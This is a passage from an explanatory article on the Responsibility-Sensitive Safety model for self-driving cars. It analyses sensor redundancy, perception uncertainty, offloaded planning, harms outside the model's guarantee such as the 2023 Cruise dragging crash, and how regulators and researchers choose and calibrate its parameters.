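Crossing from one part to another is also difficult, because the induction proof fails if the safe distance increases suddenly. When a car 41 m behind another reaches ice, its safe distance can jump to 695 m. The car has to slow down before it gets there, so Koopman and colleagues suggest switching to an icy micro-ODD before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if nobody has seen ice.

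Koopman and colleagues propose Bayesian reasoning for choosing between micro-ODDs. The car starts with an estimate of how likely a hazard is and revises it as evidence comes in. For example, a ball rolling into the street makes it much more likely that a child will follow, so the car should slow right down. Reports from other vehicles can shift the estimate without the car having to treat them as facts. The car could also test its own brakes now and then. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs to future work.

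They keep probabilities out of the safe-distance formula because they think including them would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject calling a value the worst case when it holds only most of the time, because that "simply buries the problem". Their own scheme still has some probability of choosing the wrong micro-ODD, but engineers can at least see where that probability lies and try to measure it.

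### How rarely may the sensors fail?

For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept some probability of error from the start. Their target is for errors that make the car cause an accident to occur less than once in $10^9$ hours of driving. An average American driver spends under 300 hours a year on the road, so a person would have to live 3.3 million years to expect one such accident at that rate.

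Not every measurement error matters for this target. The researchers argue that a car which drives comfortably usually stays well away from the edge of the safe distance, so a small error in the gap seldom hides a danger. But accuracy in metres can be misleading. In their example, a stopped car is 150 m ahead and the system places it 5 m from its true position. The error is less than 3.5 per cent, yet it can put the car on the roadside when it is really in the ego vehicle's lane. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, it should already be braking at 3 m/s². The researchers therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

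Checking directly whether the sensing system meets the target would take more than $10^9$ hours of recordings, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The proposed solution is to build three sensing subsystems that use different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. A miss then occurs only if at least two subsystems miss the same danger, and a ghost, or false alarm, only if at least two raise the same false alarm.

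Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$ in an hour, and raises a false alarm with probability at most $p$. The researchers assume that for any two subsystems, the probability of both making the same kind of error is at most

$$c \times \mathbb{P}[\text{first fails}] \times \mathbb{P}[\text{second fails}] .$$

If the failures are independent, $c$ is 1. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so the probability of either error in the combined system is at most $6cp^2$. When each subsystem fails once in $10^5$ hours, this bound is $6c \times 10^{-10}$. With $c = 1$, that is below the target of $10^{-9}$, which is why the researchers say that about $10^5$ hours of data are enough.

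The result leaves little room for error in the assumption. The bound stays below the target only if $c$ is less than about 1.7, meaning that two subsystems fail together less than about 1.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

### Do different sensors fail independently?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the assumption of approximate independence by comparing how sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they expect the camera to miss real objects and the lidar to mistake droplets for objects. Since they count missed objects and false detections separately, they think approximate independence is likely even in fog. They add that a car whose sensors report poor conditions will drive slowly,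 so a false alarm will do less damage.

The sensors plausibly often fail differently, as this argues, but the calculation requires that they almost never fail together. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $r$, they fail together with a probability of about $p^2 + rp$. For $p = 10^{-5}$, keeping $c$ below 1.7 requires a correlation of less than 0.00001. One unusual object that both subsystems tend to overlook could easily raise the correlation above that limit.

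Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often neural networks make errors on the same images. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Errors were correlated at close to 0.60 even between the most different networks. Special training brought the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse.

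They also imitated different sensors by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to save as much test data as independence would allow.

If a correlation of 0.60 held for two subsystems in a car that each fail once in $10^5$ hours, they would fail together about once in 170,000 hours, some 6,000 times as often as the target permits. The digit experiments show that separate development is not enough to make errors independent, but they don't establish how strongly camera and radar errors are correlated. Two views of a digit are more alike than a photograph and a radar echo, and the researchers could measure a correlation only because their networks make mistakes far more often than once in $10^5$ hours.

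RSS uses the distance to the vehicle ahead, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that learned estimates of this distance can have larger errors in rain and fog.

In principle, engineers could measure how often the subsystems fail together, but $10^5$ hours would be too few. If two subsystems failed together once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the target rate, a test of that length would still have a 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. And if the engineers test each subsystem on its own recordings, as the small data requirement allows, they cannot observe joint failures. The independence assumption replaces most of the $10^9$ hours of evidence, and verifying it by observation alone would take a comparable amount of driving.

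Engineers look for an argument that needs less data because demonstrating the safety of camera perception directly is hardly practical. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output in 2019.

### Building uncertainty into the rules

Ordinary RSS compares a single estimate of the gap with the safe distance. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *PURSS* (2020) that this relies on perfect perception, and they extend the rules to handle uncertainty. The sensing system reports a set of states that the world might credibly be in, and an action is acceptable only if it would be acceptable in every one of them. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Assurance of ML-Based Perception* describes this set as depending on a chosen level of confidence.

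Suppose both cars seem to be travelling at 20 m/s, but the ego vehicle's measurements could be wrong by 2 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the leader's speed. If the leader is really doing 19 m/s, it will stop sooner, so the safe distance is about 37 m. The true gap may also be 2 m shorter than measured, so the ego vehicle must measure a gap of 39 m instead of 34 m. If its designers want more confidence and allow for errors three times as large, the measured gap must be 47 m.

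The extra caution should not make the rules impossible to follow. Braking both lengthwise and sideways satisfies a car's duties to any number of neighbours at once, so it should also satisfy its duties under every credible estimate of a single neighbour. But the car must leave larger gaps, and it may brake for dangers that are not there.

The guarantee depends on the reported confidence being accurate. If the system reports 99.9 per cent confidence but the true state lies outside its set one time in fifty, the car will be less safe than its designers believe. An object that the sensors miss completely is a harder problem, because there is no estimate to put a margin around. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes related work in which Salay and colleagues score a perception error by how much worse the resulting action could be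 than one based on a reference system. Their case study covered confusion between types of road user. It did not cover uncertainty about whether an object exists, which they left to future work.

Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, set the margin from a risk threshold, which limits the probability that the car keeps less distance than RSS would require if its perception were perfect. A stricter threshold means a larger gap. Koopman and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of probabilistic formula. It weakens the guarantee from "always, under these assumptions" to "with at least this probability", but it also gives a regulator a figure to examine.

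Engineers can also express weak brakes as a margin. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) represents all the error in a car's braking as an additional delay, long enough to cover the largest error in position during a stop. The self-driving car with hot brakes needed 18 m more than expected to stop, which is equivalent to a delay of about 0.9 s. Adding this to the car's 0.3 s response time gives about 1.2 s in the calculation, similar to the response time of a slow human driver.

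Another approach keeps the RSS rules unchanged and tries to stop bad estimates from reaching them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* starts with a controller that would be safe with perfect perception, and adjusts the estimated state when the true state could be dangerous. Its safety guarantee holds only while perception errors stay within stated limits. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that networks that report their own uncertainty can flag doubtful outputs but can't provide a deterministic guarantee. Its design pairs learned perception with a separate safety layer that engineers can verify, much as the simplex architecture does for the driving policy.

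### Planning on a distant computer

The response time is uncertain too, especially if some computing happens outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a car that can send its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a mobile network. This saves energy and computing power on board, but the messages take time.

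To measure the delay, the researchers made an imaginary object appear in front of a simulated car and timed its reaction over 500 runs, with the planning done either on board or on the server. In 99 per cent of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 s with on-board planning and within 0.450 s with the server. With the example values for a pair of cars at 20 m/s, these times give safe distances of 34.7 m and 38.8 m, so using the server adds about 4 m to the safe distance.

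Dehler and colleagues add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, so the car doesn't have to stop offloading as soon as the gap falls below 38.8 m, as it would under a simpler rule. If the car keeps its own planner running slowly in the background, it can switch back to it in 0.054 s, and the switch and the local response together take 0.373 s. In the same example, that response time requires a gap of 36.4 m. Between 36.4 m and 38.8 m, the car keeps using the server but prepares to switch. Below 36.4 m, it plans on board and carries out the proper response.

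In six simulated scenarios, the car spent less time using the server than under the researchers' earlier methods, particularly at junctions. It also spent much less time in dangerous situations while relying on the server. The second result follows partly from the design, because the researchers used RSS both to decide when to switch back and to define danger. They do not report crash rates.

They also made eight drives on roads in Ulm, with a second vehicle deliberately provoking dangerous situations. The guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the car time to prepare for a necessary one six times. In four other cases the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, so the car had no time to prepare. This matters little by itself, because an unprepared switch takes only 0.042 s longer, and a car at 20 m/s travels less than a metre in that time.

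The 99 per cent limit is a bigger concern. At ten planning cycles a second, the car exceeds its assumed response time once every ten seconds on average. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows 0.1 s later and will very probably be on time. That is reasonable if delays occur at random, but a congested network may delay many messages in a row. Their system also returns to on-board planning, but only after it detects poor service. The RSS proof requires a response time that the car never exceeds, and one late cycle in a hundred is far more frequent than one failure in $10^9$ hours.

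## What harm can a fully compliant vehicle still be part of?

People can still get hurt even if the ego vehicle's brakes, sensors and computers all perform as the model assumes and the vehicle carries out every proper response on time. RSS guarantees only that the vehicle will not cause a collision, in the model's sense of "cause", and harm can fall outside this guarantee in four ways.

| How the harm arises | Why the guarantee does not cover it | Example |
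|---|---|---|
| Somebody else causes the collision | The ego vehicle promises only not to cause one | A driver pulls in front of it with far too little room |
| A road user exceeds the behavioural assumptions | The safe distances are long enough only for behaviour within the assumed limits | A child runs out from behind a van faster than the rules allow for |
| The collision is worse than it had to be | The definitions separate collisions from near misses, but not scrapes from deaths | The car cannot avoid a crash and does nothing to soften it |
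| The response itself does harm | Compliance depends on how the car brakes and steers, not on what happens next | The car stops in a fast lane |

The San Francisco crash of January 2025, in which an SUV crashed into a queue containing an empty Waymo, belongs in the first row because the robotaxi was standing still. Other crashes are harder to sort, because knowing which car hit the other isn't enough to determine responsibility. A robotaxi hit from behind would be responsible under RSS if it had braked harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. If another car had just cut in, a robotaxi that ran into the back of it may have complied fully. An investigator would need the speeds and gaps in the last few seconds before each crash to work out how many fall outside the guarantee.

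### A car cuts in

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and a car doing 20 m/s moves into its lane 10 m ahead. With the example values used so far, the safe distance at these speeds is about 101 m, so the other driver left about a tenth of the required distance. Under RSS, he should have stopped moving sideways.

The ego vehicle takes 0.3 s to react. If it holds its speed in the meantime, the gap shrinks by 3 m, which leaves 7 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s. If it then brakes at a rate $b$ while the other car keeps a steady speed, the relative speed at impact is

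$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times b \times 7}\ \text{m/s},$$

and there is no impact if the quantity under the root is negative.

| Braking by the ego vehicle | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 10 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | Impact at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² | Impact at 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) |
| 8 m/s² | No impact, with 0.75 m to spare |

The ego vehicle's duty depends on the version of the model. The 2017 version requires a "minimal evasive effort", a fixed rate of braking for which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no figure. If a regulator set it at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle could hit the other car at 6.6 m/s with half its permitted braking unused and still be compliant.

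The fifth rule, which the 2018 version makes binding, requires more. Braking at 8 m/s² is within the limit and prevents the crash, so the ego vehicle must either brake that hard or avoid the crash in another legal way, such as moving into an empty lane.

Under the 2018 definition, the ego vehicle makes a "naive prediction" that the other car will keep its current acceleration or, if it is braking, will brake to a standstill and stay there. To count as an escape, a manoeuvre must avoid a collision under this prediction and leave the two cars out of danger at the end of a planning period, $T$.

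In the example, matching the other car's speed is therefore not enough, because two cars at 20 m/s need 34 m between them. The ego vehicle would have to brake at 8 m/s² for about 2.1 s, slowing to 13 m/s, before the gap was safe again. If the planning period $T$ were only 1.5 s and the lanes on both sides were full, no legal manoeuvre would meet the definition. The rule would then not require the car to brake hard, even though hard braking prevents the crash. This can't be what the researchers intended, and a longer $T$ would fix it.

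Braking sooner helps more than braking harder. A second before the cut-in, the other car is 20 m ahead and still crossing from the next lane. If the ego vehicle starts to react then, it needs to brake at only 2.9 m/s². The fifth rule can apply this early because it takes effect once the other driver has failed to stop his sideways movement, whereas the 2017 clause applies only when he is in front.

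### People who move faster than the model assumes

The limits in RSS describe reasonable behaviour, and some people will exceed them. For example, the 50 cm that a car must leave around a person standing in a residential street allows for an acceleration of no more than 2 m/s². In a footnote, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration at 3.09 m/s². A person who sprang forward at 3 m/s² for the assumed response time of half a second and then slowed at 2 m/s² would cover 94 cm. A car that had left exactly 50 cm could hit that person without breaking any rule.

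If the ego vehicle can detect a running child, it uses the child's measured speed, so the child breaks an RSS assumption by speeding up too sharply or not stopping, but not simply by running fast. RSS treats a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road without stopping as having failed to respond properly. That may be a workable rule for programming a car, but it requires self-control that a six-year-old does not have.

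The rules have to assume in advance how fast a hidden child will move, and the choice makes a large difference to the injury. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars at 4 m/s, starting 2 m from the ego vehicle's path. The child reaches that path in half a second. Under the 2017 formula, the ego vehicle would be travelling at no more than about 11 km/h. After reacting for 0.3 s and braking at 4 m/s² for 0.2 s, it would hit the child at about 8 km/h.

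Under the 2018 version, if the limit on a hidden child's sideways speed is close to zero, the ego vehicle may pass at 30 km/h. With the same reaction, it then hits the child at 27 km/h. In both cases, the ego vehicle is compliant and is not responsible under the model.

### Scrapes and deaths count the same

The core definitions of RSS treat every collision alike, which matters most when the ego vehicle can no longer avoid one. If the cut-in were 2 m closer, the other car would enter 8 m ahead, and only 5 m would remain after the ego vehicle had reacted. Avoiding a crash by braking would then take 10 m/s², which is over the limit. If the neighbouring lanes were also full, the ego vehicle would have no legal way to avoid a crash.

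The fifth rule then requires nothing. Because the danger arose from a sideways movement, the basic proper response requires only that the ego vehicle hold its position in the lane. Read literally, the 2018 definitions allow it to continue at 30 m/s and hit the other car at a relative speed of 10 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the relative speed to 4.5 m/s. Impact energy grows with the square of relative speed, so braking would remove 80 per cent of that energy.

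The 2017 clause works better here because its fixed rate of braking applies whether or not braking can prevent the crash. Braking at 4 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 7.7 m/s. A verifier that checked only for compliance with the 2018 rules would pass both a car that braked and one that didn't, although any sensible designer would make the car brake as hard as it could.

The limit on braking can also protect the wrong person. In an earlier example, a car pulled out and stopped 23 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, with another vehicle close behind. If a pedestrian were there instead of the stopped car, the ego vehicle, which may brake at no more than 8 m/s², would hit her at about 20 km/h. Braking at 8.7 m/s² would have spared her. A driver following at the minimum safe distance of 34 m could have coped with this harder braking by braking at 4.2 m/s² instead of 4. If he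 had not, he would have hit the ego vehicle from behind at about 14 km/h. That is a much smaller harm than hitting a pedestrian at 20 km/h, but RSS has no means of comparing the two.

Stationary objects cause a similar difficulty. A legal escape must avoid the offending road user and respect the ego vehicle's duties to all the others, but the definition does not mention walls or trees. Taken literally, it would allow a swerve into a bridge pillar. Designers presumably treat the pillar as a stationary road user, although Mobileye's survey of crash types leaves out crashes into stationary objects.

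The researchers consider severity in one place, when they defend the 2017 rule for children hidden from view, but their argument relies on a comparison of speeds that the 2018 version drops.

### When the response does the damage

In the first cut-in, a third driver could be following the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, only 11 m behind. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² until the gap in front is safe again. The driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes just as hard, but still hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h).

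If the ego vehicle had stopped braking when it matched the other car's speed, then reopened the gap gently, the driver behind would have avoided hitting it by about a metre. Both manoeuvres are legal escapes if the planning period is long enough, and the rules do not rank the one that avoids the second crash above the other. The tailgating driver is responsible under the model, which is fair, but the passengers in the back of the ego vehicle may still be injured.

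A car can also cause harm by stopping. If the situation stays dangerous, the proper response brings the car to a stop, and it may wait there until the gap is safe. On a motorway, it can end up stopped in a lane where others are travelling at 30 m/s. A driver at that speed who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 158 m to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 77 km/h.

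The 2018 rules for hidden road users apply to this case, but awkwardly. They set minimum and maximum speeds that a driver may assume for an unseen car, and they forbid every car to create a situation outside those limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no values. If the minimum is zero, drivers must approach every blind bend slowly enough to stop for a stationary car. If it is above zero, they need not expect a stationary car, but a car whose proper response is to stop just past the bend then violates the minimum. The proof that a compliant action always exists therefore seems to require a minimum of zero wherever a proper response might make a car stop.

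### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Engineers therefore have reason to make a stopped car leave the traffic lane. On 2 October 2023, a stopped robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along the road while trying to leave its lane. The crash was not a test of RSS, which is another company's model, but it involved several of the harms that a guarantee like RSS's does not cover.

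Cruise (2024) filed two reports with California's Public Utilities Commission about the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. According to the reports, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After their light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan.

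The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h, carried her along and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed 0.78 s before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi started to brake only 0.25 s before contact, hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. The police concluded that the Nissan's driver, who fled, was most at fault.

About 1.8 s after the impact, the robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath. Almost immediately it moved again to pull over, dragging her for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h before a mismatch in its wheels' rotation made it stop. The state's motor vehicle department said that this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The department suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers three weeks after the crash.

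#### Was the first impact unavoidable?

In a blog post about the findings, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", which Exponent's calculations do not quite support. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking 0.78 s before contact, when it was 6.55 m from the point of impact. But she landed at that same moment, so the car would have had no time to recognise her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take at least 1.1 s to react even to a hazard they expect.

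With the example values for RSS, a car that began to react when the pedestrian landed would also have hit her. After a response time of 0.3 s, it would have hit her at about 21 km/h if it braked at 4 m/s², and at about 6 km/h if it braked at 8 m/s². Because braking could not have prevented the collision, the fifth rule would not have required the car to brake, even though a slower impact would have mattered a great deal to her.

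A car that reacted to the first collision would have had much longer. The Nissan hit the woman in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.1 s before she landed in its lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car could have heeded several warnings: a pedestrian had stopped in a traffic lane, another car was driving towards her, and it then hit her. Exponent found that the robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. It had compared each path with its own but had not checked whether the two might collide with each other. Exponent counted this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

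RSS has the same gap by design. It compares the car with each neighbour separately, so it does not predict what two neighbours will do to each other. A compliant car would have no duty to slow down for the Nissan, which was in another lane, or for the pedestrian, who had left its path. A good driving policy could still slow down for both.

#### Why did the car move again?

The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision with the woman as a side impact. It was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact, but to make an emergency stop where it was after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not register this, and the car drove on to find a better place to stop. Its side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

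The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be objectively minimal. He argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move without approval from a person, such as a member of the fleet's remote staff. This car set off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and the remote staff connected when it was already pulling over.

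In places without marked routes, RSS lets a stationary car drive off only if it heads away from the other party. A similar rule would have kept the robotaxi still if it had detected that the woman was underneath it. But the robotaxi mistakenly located her at its side, so the rule could have let it drive off. The dragging was therefore partly a failure of perception, but also of the instructions, which gave priority to a tidy parking position over finding out where the injured person was.

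### Will drivers take advantage of a car that always yields?

A car that avoids every crash it can may also change how other people drive. Under RSS, an automated car gives up its priority when somebody else takes it. Templeton (2019) objects in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* that once drivers know this, they will cut in front of automated cars whenever it suits them, and pedestrians will walk out as if the cars were not there. He expects this to slow traffic for everybody, to be unpleasant or dangerous for passengers, and to create further risks through sudden stops.

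Mobileye disputes the charge that RSS makes cars timid. It argues that a car that can calculate exactly how much room it needs can use gaps that a more cautious car would not, and so merge "in an assertive, yet safe, manner". Templeton accepts that RSS is supposed to make bolder driving possible, but his objection is about what happens after someone else has taken the gap.

Human drivers also yield, and Mobileye observes that they "prefer to be safe rather than correct". Templeton replies that people's unreliability protects them. A driver who cuts in front of a human has to leave some margin in case the human is slow to brake, but he can leave almost none in front of an automated car.

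A reader who debated Templeton under his article expected cut-ins to cause only minor inconvenience. That is right for a single cut-in at a steady speed. The ego vehicle ends up one safe distance and one car's length further back, or about 39 m at 20 m/s, which delays it by 2 seconds. Sudden cut-ins at high speed are more serious, as the example with the tailgating driver shows. RSS makes that driver responsible for keeping his distance, but assigning blame doesn't protect the people he hits. The danger is smaller in slow city traffic. Templeton himself notes that a car doing 15 km/h can stop in about 3 m.

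His most radical remedy is for empty automated cars to refuse to yield perhaps one time in a hundred and let a gentle collision happen. If a bump cost a driver who cuts in $2,000, each cut-in would cost the driver $20 on average, which is a lot to pay to save a few seconds. He also suggests that fleets record the number plates of repeat offenders and yield to them less readily.

The reader objected that hitting someone you could have avoided is illegal as well as wrong. Whatever the courts would decide, the fifth rule of RSS forbids it whenever a legal escape exists. Hitting another car gently would also be hard on a motorway. In the first cut-in, braking at 7 m/s² leads to an impact at a relative speed of 1.4 m/s. If the gap were half a metre shorter than measured, that would rise to 3 m/s, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s or more.

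The reader preferred that automated cars assert themselves before a conflict arises, by edging into a junction to show that they intend to go, as Waymo's cars had learned to do. This is compatible with RSS as long as the car can still respond properly. Templeton thought the tactic would stop working once drivers learned that the car always backs down in the end.

Both could accept another of his proposals, in which companies record the worst offenders and pass the evidence to the police, although the reader wanted this only if the problem became serious. This proposal fits RSS best because the car always yields and the penalty comes later. It might also work on pedestrians, whom nobody in the debate wanted to deter with a bump. The reader doubted that pedestrians needed deterring, and suggested that they should perhaps have priority in most of these situations.

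## Who sets the parameters, and how do they fare against real traffic?

How much room a compliant car leaves and how often it must give way depend on the values used in the formulas. RSS prescribes no values for the response time or the braking rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, because each value determines what drivers may assume about everyone else. Mobileye describes a more collective process in which the industry and standards bodies would agree on the values, probably with regulators leading.

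### What a cautious number costs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of parameter values as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. With more cautious values, the guarantee holds in more situations, but cars keep longer gaps and traffic slows down. In their extreme example, the car in front is expected to brake infinitely hard, so a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

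The table shows the trade-off for two cars travelling at 20 m/s. The first row uses the example values from earlier sections, and each later row changes one of those values. The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and follows at exactly the safe distance.

| Values | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example values ($a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ = 4 m/s², $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ = 8 m/s²) | 34 m | 1.7 s | 1,800 |
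| $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ raised to 6 m/s² | 16 m | 0.8 s | 3,400 |
| $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ raised to 10 m/s² | 39 m | 2.0 s | 1,600 |
| $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ infinite | 59 m | 3.0 s | 1,100 |

Raising $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the gap and nearly doubles the number of cars that a lane can carry. But the ego vehicle must then brake 50% harder whenever it comes too close to the car in front, which passengers will notice. It also needs a road with a friction coefficient of at least 0.61 instead of 0.41. If it follows at 16 m but can brake at only 4 m/s², it can hit the car in front at about 43 km/h.

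The two braking rates also need different kinds of evidence. $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is a commitment about the ego vehicle's own braking, which its maker can test on a track. But the ego vehicle can't know what brakes another car has, so $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ is an assumption, and someone has to choose its value from traffic data or a regulator has to set it by rule.

A single set of values will also suit some roads better than others. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues object that RSS cannot adapt its parameters to the scenario, which may make a car unsafe or inefficient. The original RSS paper does allow separate values for wet and icy roads but has no method for switching between them.

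### A standard without values

In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that applies to any safety model for automated driving, including RSS. For each of several common road scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a model must take into account.

*Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022) gives examples of these lists. When the ego vehicle follows another car, its model must include a limit on how hard that car may brake. If another driver is behind the ego vehicle, the model must also include that driver's highest acceleration, gentlest braking and longest response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it must include a top speed, a response time and a limit on how quickly the pedestrian can change direction.

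The standard gives all these limits as symbols, without values. It counts behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but it does not set a minimum rate. One developer could assume that cars in front never brake harder than 7 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s², and both would have included the required assumption. The lists cover only other road users, so the standard does not cover the behaviour guaranteed for the ego vehicle. A developer could therefore raise $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ from 4 to 6 m/s² without changing any listed assumption.

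The same presentation describes IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides "a framework for acceptable risk". The framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it has no pass mark for any scenario. IEEE's working group says that errors in perception and prediction are out of scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two such numbers set by regulation. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping counts any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German number, the safe distance at 20 m/s is 39 m, almost exactly the two-second gap learner drivers are taught to keep.

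For pedestrians, the published measurements hardly narrow the choice of parameters. The working group reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. In one study, people crossing illegally at junctions averaged 1.8 m/s and reached at most 4.6 m/s. Other entries give a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, which is about as fast as Usain Bolt has ever run. A pedestrian 2 m from the car's path reaches it in 1.1 s at 1.8 m/s, 0.4 s at 4.6 m/s and 0.16 s at 12.4 m/s. At the highest speed, she would be in front of the car before a response time of 0.3 s had passed.

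Since 2022, IEEE has added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, which describes ways to choose values for a particular setting and check them against a safety target. It has also approved a draft amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a-2025, which the working group lists as awaiting publication. The amendment's stated scope is still a minimum set of assumptions, so it presumably leaves the values open too. The working group has no other projects under way.

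Developers therefore still choose most of the values themselves. The Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) in Arizona, whose members include Mobileye, wants to narrow the choice for the United States. In its *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project, IAM plans to find representative values in existing recordings of American drivers.

### Fitting the values to ordinary driving

Researchers calibrate RSS using naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people making their usual journeys in cars fitted with sensors. They look for the parameter values that best separate safe driving from dangerous driving. Crashes are too rare to supply enough examples, so most of the evidence has to come from uneventful journeys.

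Elli (2021), who worked at Intel, calibrated RSS with American data on car following, using a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of values, keeps the best and recombines them. The calibration for human drivers had a response time of 1.92 s, which Elli then replaced with an assumed 0.5 s for an automated car. Xu, Wang and colleagues also calibrated RSS for car following, in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) used data from Los Angeles and also avoided relying heavily on crashes.

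Calibrated values need to be used as a set. Putting Elli's response time of 1.92 s into the formula with the other example values unchanged gives a safe distance of 88 m at 20 m/s, compared with 40 m for a response time of 0.5 s. At that speed, 88 m is 4.4 seconds of travel, and hardly anyone leaves that much room. A regulator who took the response time from one study and the braking rates from another could end up with a rule that no driver follows.

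Ordinary driving is also weak evidence of extreme behaviour. If nobody in a set of recordings brakes harder than 6 m/s², and the researchers use that as $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the safe distance at 20 m/s falls from 34 m to 26 m. If a driver in front then brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes only as hard as RSS requires, it hits the car in front at about 29 km/h.

Calibration also affects how often human drivers are found to keep the RSS distance. Someone following 25 m behind another car at 20 m/s breaks the rule if $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is 4 m/s² but keeps it if the value is 6 m/s². A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the parameters used to calculate it. If researchers chose those parameters so that ordinary driving would count as safe, a high rate partly reflects their choice.

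### Replaying near-crashes with RSS

Several groups have taken dangerous moments from recordings and simulated how a car with RSS would have handled them in place of the human driver. In the largest of these studies, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) took 6,146 cases of car following on motorways, including 223 near-crashes, from a study of drivers in Shanghai. They then added RSS to two standard programs for controlling a car's speed.

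Hassanin and colleagues considered the original distances too conservative. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) had also noted that RSS makes traffic less efficient by requiring long following distances. Hassanin and colleagues therefore replaced the formula's maximum acceleration during the response time with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, or zero if it was slowing down. They also added a small gap for cars at a standstill.

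With the example values, the first change reduces the safe distance from 34 m to 31 m for a car holding a steady 20 m/s. The modified controllers drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and kept closer to the car in front. But the required gap now jumps by 3 m when the car starts to accelerate at 2 m/s², and the induction proof depends on the gap changing gradually. This may be why the modification caused some unstable acceleration, which the researchers had to correct in the controllers. They report that the change did not affect safety, but their evidence comes from simulation, and the original proof doesn't cover the new formula.

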